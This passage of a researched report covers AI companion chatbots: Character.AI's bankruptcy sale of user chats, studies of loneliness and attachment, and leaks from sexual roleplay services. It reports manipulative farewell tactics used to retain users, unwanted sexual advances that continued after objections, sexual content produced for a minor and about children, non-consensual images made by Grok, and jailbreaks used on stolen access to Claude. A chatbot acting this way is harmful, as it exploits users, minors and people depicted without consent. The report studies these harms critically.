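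Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, in the same week that Garcia dismissed her case. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. It did not say how much each factor contributed, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

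In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. Disney has now won the right to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds.

A less familiar company bid for the platform itself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The judge insisted on knowing who was behind it, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

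The sale included users' private conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. By their count, there were more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

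Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said that the buyer would keep the platform running, that adults would keep their characters and chat histories, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would pass to the buyer. The last promise depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and Kentucky's complaint gives reason to doubt that it does.

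The court will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company has asked for permission to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with unsettled claims over past chats may have to seek compensation from what remains of the old company rather than from the new owner. The company's announcement of the auction result leaves open whether it will delete or keep the minors' chats. Deleting them would protect the minors' privacy but destroy much of the evidence researchers would need to find out what effects the chats had.

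## Does companionship with an AI help or harm the people who use it?

In experiments, talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely for a while, but a month of regular conversations has brought little or no lasting benefit on average. Studies that follow users for a year link heavier use to slightly worse outcomes, although they can't show that the chatbot is the cause. Much of this evidence comes from randomised trials, so it is stronger than any of the evidence in the court cases.

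### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments that found a benefit. In one, adults spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Among the 54 people who knew they were talking to an AI, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. Talking to a person had nearly the same effect (0.24). YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

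The team excluded about half of the 601 people it recruited because they failed a check that they understood the questions, but the results held when those people were included. The human partner was a stranger from the same recruitment site, so the near-tie doesn't mean Jessie was as good as a friend.

In a week-long version, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes every day, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.20 standard deviations during each chat, and scores after the chat were about 5 points lower than the control group's. But loneliness declined about as fast over the week in the control group, so there was no sign that the daily relief accumulated. The control group also had nothing to do while the others chatted, so any pleasant activity might have provided some of the benefit.

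A third experiment, with 1,381 people, is more informative about the cause because all the participants used the same model, GPT-4, with different system prompts. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Participants rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Since the model was the same, these differences came from the character it was told to play. The software also replaced explicit messages with a placeholder before GPT-4 received them, so people evidently don't need an uncensored model to get this kind of relief.

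### After a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of continued conversations. They found a direction in Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this direction made the model warm and personal, with simulated feelings and claims of lived experience, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of different warmth for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

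At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more during each chat, but after a month they had made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04, also too small to distinguish from zero.

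People who had talked to the warm versions still became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points. Attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway from Llama's default manner to that setting.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Showing this pattern is much weaker than a diagnosis of addiction, because it depends only on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, and many of these people may have had no trouble stopping.

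People assigned to discuss personal matters with the chatbot ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to discuss British politics, and they relied on the chatbot more. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the personal group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the personal conversations may have taken the place of something more useful rather than done damage themselves.

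*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports another four-week trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. They detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whatever their assigned group.

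Fang and colleagues randomised how people talked to the chatbot but not how much, so that last result doesn't establish that heavy use is harmful. People who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none, because everyone had one.

The absence of significant effects is only moderately reassuring. For average scores, the formula given earlier for the number of people needed in each group becomes

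n ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With about 327 people for each type of voice, d is about 0.22. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, although adjusting for people's starting scores would have helped somewhat.

Smaller trials also provide little evidence of a lasting benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

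### Two weeks without AI

In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

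Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group would be less lonely than about 54 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a final survey. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person (0.18) and having more social support (0.10), but their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

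Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4 percent of these participants, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of conversation topics. Some participants said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI. An ordinary assistant can apparently replace some human contact even when people mostly don't use it for company.

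The result is limited because everyone knew which group they were in, and people willing to give up AI for $40 a week may have been ready to cut down anyway. Loneliness fell no more among heavy daily users than among light ones, which doesn't fit well with a simple theory that more time with AI means more loneliness. People who had held their accounts longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

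### Do companions cause loneliness, or does loneliness lead to companions?

Surveys often find that people with AI companions are lonelier than other people. This pattern would appear even if companions had no effect on loneliness, as long as lonely people were more likely to seek them out.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use an AI companion, as do 180 of the other 700, and the companion has no effect on anyone.

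| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 150 | 180 | 45% |
| Do not use one | 150 | 520 | 22% |

Users are twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, only because lonely people were more likely to choose a companion. Suppose the companion then helps 30 of the 150 lonely users stop being lonely. That leaves 120 of the 330 users lonely, or 36 percent, compared with 22 percent of non-users. A survey would link companions with loneliness even though their only effect was to reduce it.

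The largest recent survey of young people, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, gives it as 15,925. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

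The survey results also imply that most people with an AI companion had a close friend they saw in person. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33 percent used an AI companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used one, they would make up just over a fifth of companion users. Most people with an AI companion gave the relationship a middling rating. Almost half of those in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

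News reports can make this sort of evidence sound stronger than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The companions may have made these users lonelier, as the headline suggests, but people with few friends also have other reasons to be unhappy.

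Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful because they show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

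The evidence for that second step is weaker. It comes from a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use no longer predicted a decline. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that less than half of the sample completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

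Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people on a dedicated companion service. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people had used the service at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But people who used it heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this indirect effect:

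−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

This association is very small, and the direction of causation is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues measured current use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed might have stopped going out and then turned to Character.AI, which would produce the same results. The association is even harder to interpret because 63 percent of participants dropped out, and people who used the service intensively at the start were less likely to return. Statistical corrections can only partly make up for losing them.

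| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, first experiment | 54 using the AI | 15 minutes | Before and after | Loneliness down 0.25 SD |
| De Freitas and colleagues, second experiment | 676 | 1 week | Daily survey only | Loneliness down 0.20 SD during each chat |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice; type of conversation | No significant effect |
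| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold model | No effect on health; more attachment |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Loneliness down 0.10 SD without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More than 2,000 | 1 year | None assigned | Isolation and use predicted each other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 at follow-up | 1 year | None assigned | Indirect link of about −0.02 SD |

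*SD = standard deviations.*

These studies seem to disagree largely because they measured people at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured them minutes after a pleasant conversation, while the month-long trials measured them at the end of the month. A companion could comfort someone every evening and still leave them no less lonely a month later. The averages could also hide people who benefit greatly, such as someone housebound, and others who withdraw from their friends.

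### How companions behave

What a companion writes can also harm users, even if average loneliness doesn't change. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examined Replika conversations users had shared on Reddit and identified 13 types of harmful behaviour in six categories. One category, relational transgression, made up 25.9 percent of the harmful behaviour. It includes disregard, such as brushing off something the user has just confided, which would be unhelpful from an assistant but can hurt from a supposed partner.

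The 25.9 percent is a share of the harmful examples, not of all Replika conversations. People are more likely to post a disturbing exchange than a dull one, and some users deliberately tested Replika with morally dubious scenarios. The study is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it happens.

In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika on Google's app store and found 800 that complained of unwanted sexual advances. Reviewers described uninvited sexual messages that continued after they objected. Some had wanted only a friend or someone to confide in. The 800 are about 2 percent of the negative reviews, but this figure doesn't measure how common harassment is among users, because the sample leaves out satisfied users and many people who felt harassed probably left without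 writing a review.

These complaints are about models failing to respect users' wishes, not about their willingness to write sexual content. A model that rarely refuses could still stop when asked if its developer trained it to follow the user's lead. Intact refusals don't guarantee this, as Ghate and colleagues found with game villains.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how AI companions respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model pose as a user on six companion apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said it was leaving, and the researchers examined the companion's answer. They repeated this 200 times on each app.

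More than a third of the 1,200 answers used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, some hinted that the user would miss something, and others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Such replies could come from training for engagement, as in the earlier example of Rowan, or from love stories in the model's training data.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app.

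The audit used simulated users who had exchanged only a few messages, so these tactics may be more or less common in relationships that have lasted for months. One of the six apps, Flourish, which is designed to support well-being, showed no sign of them, which suggests that an AI companion doesn't need them.

### Losing a companion

Replika's users were harmed in another way in February 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay. Companions that had been affectionate for months or years began to deflect sexual messages. Users described the change as a bereavement or a rejection, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

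In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and other colleagues studied how users reacted to the update. Many felt that a different companion had replaced the one they knew. Those who felt this way were more likely to mourn the old version and to value the new one less. In related surveys, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than they would other products. People who post on a forum or answer a survey about their companion are probably among the most attached, so these findings may not describe the typical user.

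The distress came from Replika tightening its limits on sexual content. The same change may have been a relief to users who had complained of unwanted advances. Replika had given those users too little control over sexual content, and then it took control away from others. Neither group's experience shows how permissive a companion should be in general, but sudden changes clearly carry their own risks.

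Attachment can form quickly enough to matter for more than a few devoted users. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single conversation. Some of this is politeness, but those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't.

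The circumstances may explain why losing a companion causes grief while giving up ChatGPT made people slightly less lonely. Zhao and colleagues' participants had agreed to the break, were paid for it and knew that their accounts would still be there afterwards. Most had also been using ChatGPT for work. Replika's users had no warning and didn't know whether the change was permanent. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) similarly argues that the effects of a disruption probably depend on its nature and on how the service handles it. The uncertainty over Character.AI during its bankruptcy resembled Replika's change more than it did a voluntary break.

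### Would an unrestricted model be better or worse?

None of these studies compared a restricted model with an unrestricted version of the same model, so they can't show whether refusals make users more or less lonely or dependent. Kirk and colleagues came closest, with a controlled study that varied how relationship-seeking one model's responses were. But they didn't vary how much it refused, and its safety training stayed in place throughout.

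In the third experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a control chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect on loneliness. Because it wouldn't hold a conversation, this result shows little about the effect of a companion that talks freely and refuses only sexual or dangerous requests.

A restricted companion could be worse for a lonely person than an uncensored one if its refusals feel like rejection. But a companion that never objects might agree that the user's friends are worthless, or go along with a plan to stop seeing them. Comparing users of existing services would not show which is better for users, because people who seek out uncensored companions probably differ from other users in many ways.

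A trial could separate the influence of warmth from that of refusals by using four versions of one companion: warm or reserved, and with or without refusals. Because abliteration has side effects, researchers would need to check that the versions with and without refusals were equally warm. By the formula above, detecting an average difference of 0.10 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people using versions with refusals and as many using versions without, or roughly 3,100 in all. Kirk and colleagues' two experiments together had more participants than that. Ethics is a harder problem than sample size, because researchers would have to exclude people at risk of suicide, who may be the ones for whom a refusal matters most.

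## What have leaks and investigations shown about sexual roleplay services?

In the leaked chats that researchers have read from sexual roleplay services, most of the text was adult fantasy and a small part was about fictional children. Leaks are the main source of evidence because the services publish little about what people write, and models run on people's own computers leave no record that outsiders can study.

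*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* recorded what young people typed and found sexual and romantic roleplay among the most common uses. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* examined public character descriptions on Character.AI and found that 21 percent of the popular ones that gave an age included a character between 13 and 17. The service allowed users of those ages at the time, so the figure doesn't by itself indicate anything sexual. Neither source covers what adults write in private on services that advertise few limits.

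Leaks come from badly secured services and careless users, so they probably miss the people with the most to hide. *Harm without limits* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, describes offenders on dark-web forums warning each other not to use cloud-based models because someone could trace the users. The warning was about making images, but it applies equally to text.

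The harms fall on different people. Sexual text about an invented child depicts no real person, so whether it hurts anyone depends on what its readers do afterwards. Sexual content about a real person can hurt that person, even if they have never used the service. Leaks of intimate chats harm the users, including those who wrote nothing illegal.

### UpGuard's exposed servers

The security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for poorly secured servers running llama.cpp, free software for open-weight models. A debugging feature in llama.cpp can let strangers read the text a model is processing. In March 2025, about 400 of these servers were reachable at any one time, and 117 exposed their prompts.

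Most of the 117 were barely in use. Fifty contained a stock test question about physics, and 44 had no recorded prompt. Of the other 23, a handful held material such as quiz questions and public documents, and three were running long, elaborate erotic roleplays. These three used different open-weight models (Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b), so they were probably separate projects.

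Two of the three received new prompts frequently. UpGuard read them once a minute for 24 hours and removed duplicates, which left 952 messages, or about 40 an hour. It counted scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters of each message, where the system prompt begins. It found 108 scenarios, five of which involved child characters. The longest chat had 150 messages that day.

The five scenarios make up 4.6 percent of the 108, but this share may not be typical of sexual roleplay on open-weight models. All 108 came from two servers on one day, and nobody knows how representative those servers were. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share could only be estimated as probably between 2 and 10 percent. UpGuard could not tell how many people were writing, so one person may have written all five. The count is also approximate, because two stories with the same opening lines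 would be counted as one, and a story whose opening was slightly edited would be counted twice.

The sample shows that open-weight models wrote sexual text about children for regular users, but it can't show how common this is. Some later descriptions make the finding sound larger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020*, for example, refers to hundreds of roleplay scenarios.

### Chub AI and Muah.ai

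Journalists had already found sexual scenarios involving children on Chub AI, a commercial service where users share character cards and chat with the characters. In *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, written for *Fortune*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) reported more than 500 such scenarios among the site's thousands of characters, and said these were the most popular. The founder, who uses the name Lore, said he did not moderate the text that users submitted. Asked about the community's tastes, he said he was "disappointed, but unsurprised."

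Lore started Chub because Character.AI restricted what people could write. The site at first only hosted characters, but in July 2023 it launched its own chat service on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, with subscriptions from $5 a month. By January 2024, Lore claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue. Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed developers of uncensored chatbots, most of whom said Llama had been integral to their work.

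The open model made the business cheaper to start, but Chub chose separately not to moderate its catalogue. Other companies using Llama told *Fortune* that they screened out child characters or planned to, but the reporters found that several still made such roleplay easy. Chub has since withdrawn from Australia. It has also removed a category for its most disturbing characters. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* counted about 3,000 characters that had carried that label. Many involved child exploitation, but the label also covered other extreme material.

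A much larger set of records came from Muah.ai, a site offering "AI girlfriends". A hacker stole its database in September 2024 and showed it to reporters. According to 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, users had tried many times to create chatbots that would roleplay child abuse. The breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether a breach has exposed their details.

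Neither source gives a count of the prompts about children, so the 1.9 million figure can't be used to estimate how many users wrote them. According to Kotaku, neither 404 Media nor the hacker could confirm that Muah.ai had produced what people asked for. 404 Media describes the prompts as instructions for chatbots, while Have I Been Pwned describes them as requests for images. The breach is therefore good evidence that many people wanted this material, but weaker evidence of what the models did.

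*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, used discussions among Muah.ai's users to identify two small Dolphin models that the company had renamed as its own. Muah.ai's more expensive subscriptions, at up to $99.99 a month, offered stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Some customers were evidently willing to pay more for a model trained to refuse some requests, presumably because it wrote better.

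Muah.ai advertised that it did not actively censor its AI. Its administrator said that staff deleted child characters from the public gallery, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). But 404 Media reported that when users posted about an apparently underage character on the site's chat server, a moderator told them to discuss it in private messages. If that is accurate, the moderation hid the characters from public view without stopping people from using them.

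### Roleplay on stolen access to Claude

The best-documented case involved a moderated model. Permiso, a security company, had noticed criminals using stolen cloud accounts to run AI models, but none of the affected customers had kept logs of the requests. In June 2024, Permiso left one of its own Amazon cloud keys in public code as bait, with full logging turned on.

People began trying the key within minutes. On 5 August one user's activity rose sharply, and over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all of them sexual. The requests came from a roleplay service whose operator was running customers' chats at Permiso's expense. Amazon blocked the activity about 35 hours after the surge began.

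Permiso reported, without giving a figure, that a small percentage of the roleplay involved child sexual exploitation. Its researcher Ian Ahl told Krebs on Security (2024) that much of the rest was harmless.

Attackers on Amazon's service mostly used Anthropic's models, and Claude 3 Sonnet was clearly the most popular. The operator in this case got past Claude's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of the techniques and was working to block them. Later models may resist them better, but in 2024 a determined operator could get a moderated model to write much of what an uncensored one would have.

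Cost may explain the choice of model. Permiso's bill came to $3,500, or at most 4.7 cents per request, so a roleplay of a hundred exchanges would have cost up to $4.70. The same roleplay would cost about 79 cents on Venice's uncensored model, described earlier. An operator who isn't paying can choose the model that writes better, regardless of price.

Permiso never identified the service. Nearly every character name it looked up also appeared on Chub, but character cards are easy to copy, so any service or user could have taken them from Chub. Permiso called the evidence circumstantial. Chub told Krebs on Security that its models ran on its own infrastructure and that it did not take part in or condone illegal activity.

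A second security company, Sysdig, found a similar pattern. About 95 percent of the prompts it captured from stolen cloud access were for roleplay, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, but the report gives no figure for how many were sexual. Such records are rare because full logging is off by default, and a popular program for sharing stolen keys avoids accounts that have logging turned on.

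### Sexual content about real people

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's apps had hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that imitated celebrities, including Taylor Swift, without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three.

The Spectator's *What if AI seduces our children?* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which a Meta chatbot with the voice of the actor John Cena talked sexually with a user posing as a 14-year-old girl. Tech Policy Press describes the exchange as a graphic scenario that began after the user had stated her age. A celebrity who lends a voice to a chatbot may not expect it to be used sexually, and a real girl in that conversation would have been a second victim. Meta moderates these products, so an uncensored model can't be the explanation.

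A private text roleplay about a former partner or a classmate is harder to detect, and that person may never learn of it unless the user shares it or the service leaks it. There seems to be no good estimate of how common these text roleplays are, but researchers have counted sexual images.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which users asked xAI's Grok for images. In 1,469 of them (2.94 percent), a user requested a sexual image of another person without that person's consent, and Grok produced it. The true share could be higher, because human reviewers checked only the conversations that an AI model had flagged. Public requests may also differ from private ones, and images cause a kind of harm that text does not, because strangers can mistake them for photographs.

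Products increasingly combine roleplay with image generation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 17 reports of AI-made child abuse images on one chatbot site during two months of 2025. The site displayed the images in a gallery of characters and behind the chat window. IWF's analysts later found chatbot pages with images of children known to be victims of real abuse. IWF could not legally test whether the chatbots had made the images.

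### When private chats leak

Muah.ai promised its users privacy and encrypted communication, but the stolen prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which contained the user's real name. Anyone with the data could look up a sexual fantasy and email the person who wrote it.

Other companion services have leaked data since then. On 28 August 2025, Cybernews researchers found that the Hong Kong developer of the apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat was streaming users' conversations from an unprotected server, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. Users had sent an average of 107 messages each, Fox News reported, which comes to about 43 million in total.

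MyLovely.AI, which creates girlfriend characters, images and videos, suffered a data breach in April 2026. Heise's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai* reported, citing Have I Been Pwned, that the data was available on a dark-web forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* reported that the data contained 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to individual user IDs. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* describes a similar leak of prompts for adult images.

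| Service | People affected | What could identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | 1.9 million email addresses | Email addresses, many with real names |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | More than 400,000 users | IP addresses and device identifiers |
| MyLovely.AI | About 106,300 accounts | Email addresses; a few Discord and X usernames |
| Cuties AI | 144,000 email addresses | Email addresses, display names and avatars |

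The last column matters most for extortion. A blackmailer can write directly to an email address, but would need other data to connect a device identifier to a person. If a leaked prompt is linked to a user's name, a blackmailer may threaten to send it to the user's spouse or employer, even if the fantasy was about consenting adults.

There is little evidence that blackmailers have used the prompts leaked from Muah.ai. Two days after its first article on the site, Malwarebytes added that there were reports of active extortion attempts, but it didn't know whether the blackmailers had used the prompts or only the email addresses. According to Deccan Herald, the extortion claim came from a social media post. A blackmailer could also threaten everyone whose email address leaked without reading any prompts, so even people who had written nothing about children could be accused of having done so.

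People who have never used a companion app are also at risk. Kaspersky's *AI and the new reality of sextortion* describes unprotected databases of AI-generated sexual images, some made from innocent photographs of real people. Criminals could use those images to threaten the people in them.

Refusals have little effect on whether a service leaks data. In March 2026, the security company Oversecured reported flaws in several popular companion and chatbot apps on Google Play, including one app that contained the developer's private cloud key (*That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book*, 2026). A permissive service probably holds more compromising material, because people can write things there that other services would block, but moderated companions also collect confessions that users would hate to see published. Chats can also change hands legally. *Private chats could be part of this AI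 company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that adults' chat histories would pass to the buyer in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale.

### Does fictional abuse text replace real abuse or lead to it?

Chub's founder told Weiss and Sternlicht that it was good for people to have this material without a real child being involved. He has a financial interest in this argument, but others have taken it seriously. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, told them that such chatbots might protect real children, though he thought it was too early for firm conclusions. In 2018, before current AI models, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri explored whether fictional material could prevent abuse by giving people another outlet.

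The opposing view is that the material leads people towards abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. Some people may grow used to adult pornography and look for something more extreme. Others, who already have a sexual interest in children but have never acted on it, may try AI material because it seems safe and then lose their inhibitions.

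Both sides draw on the psychologist Michael Seto's model of sexual offending. In this model, a sexual interest in children may motivate abuse, but the person usually also needs something that makes acting on it easier, such as alcohol, poor self-control or access to a child. The two sides disagree about whether fictional material reduces abuse by satisfying the sexual interest or increases it by weakening self-control.

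The evidence for substitution is indirect. A 2011 study by Milton Diamond and colleagues linked wider access to pornography, including child abuse material, with lower rates of sexual offending across a population. Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that the study was not a controlled experiment and that many other things can change in a country at the same time.

*Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer comparison. It describes a survey in which owners of child-like sex dolls were less likely to express a tendency towards abuse than non-owners who were also attracted to children. The dolls may have helped, or people with more self-control may have been more likely to buy them.

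The main evidence for the gateway argument concerns images of real abuse. In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues surveyed people who had searched for such images on the dark web. Of the 1,546 people in the analysis, 42 percent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing the images. More frequent viewing was associated with more contact.

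These figures are alarming, but they don't show that viewing the images caused the contact. People already inclined to approach children may also look at more images, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had never viewed any. Only a small minority of the 108,330 people who opened the survey answered it. Even if viewing images of real abuse does lead to contact, written fiction might have a weaker effect or none.

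Protect Children's *2KNOW* reports that some people who view real abuse images say they do so to avoid harming a child directly. They may sincerely believe this, but it is also a convenient justification, and the children in those images have already been abused.

The closest study to this question is *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (Lievesley and Harper, 2026). Among 733 people attracted to children, those who used fictional sexual material about children reported more willingness to offend, but this link disappeared when the analysis controlled for other factors. Willingness was instead higher among people with permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children, and lower among those who were sexually satisfied.

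This is only modest evidence against a strong gateway effect. Willingness to offend is different from offending, and people may not report their willingness honestly. If fictional material made people's attitudes more permissive, adjusting for those attitudes would also hide part of the harm it caused.

Both effects could occur in different people. Suppose that, among 10,000 users, fictional material stops 100 from abusing a child and leads 150 others to do it. The 100 could truthfully say it helped them, although there would be 50 more abusers overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which group is larger.

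AI roleplay also differs from the material in these studies. Several of Ó Ciardha and colleagues' strongest objections to AI images don't apply to text about an invented child. Such text doesn't use real victims' photographs or lead police to spend time trying to identify children who don't exist. Their concern about customisation may apply more strongly to text, because a chatbot responds to the user and can continue a story for months. A service trained for engagement might also learn to push the story further whenever that kept the user typing.

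The IWF rejects the substitute argument because no evidence supports it for AI-made abuse images. There is also no direct evidence that AI text has a gateway effect. Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who call AI images harmless, but leave room for research into carefully controlled material that could help some people avoid offending. Randomly assigning people to such material would be unethical and in many places illegal. Researchers could instead follow people attracted to children over several years, recording their attitudes and behaviour before any of them start using roleplay services.

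## How do these risks differ from catastrophic misuse?

In catastrophic misuse, someone asks an AI model to help them harm other people. In companionship, the person harmed is often the user, who may never have asked for anything a safety-trained model would refuse. Refusals therefore protect more directly against weapons and cyberattacks than against dependence or despair. The risks still overlap because removing a model's refusals usually removes them for every subject, so a model modified for roleplay may also help with weapons or cyberattacks.

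### The two kinds of harm compared

| | Catastrophic misuse | Roleplay and companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends harm | The user | Usually nobody |
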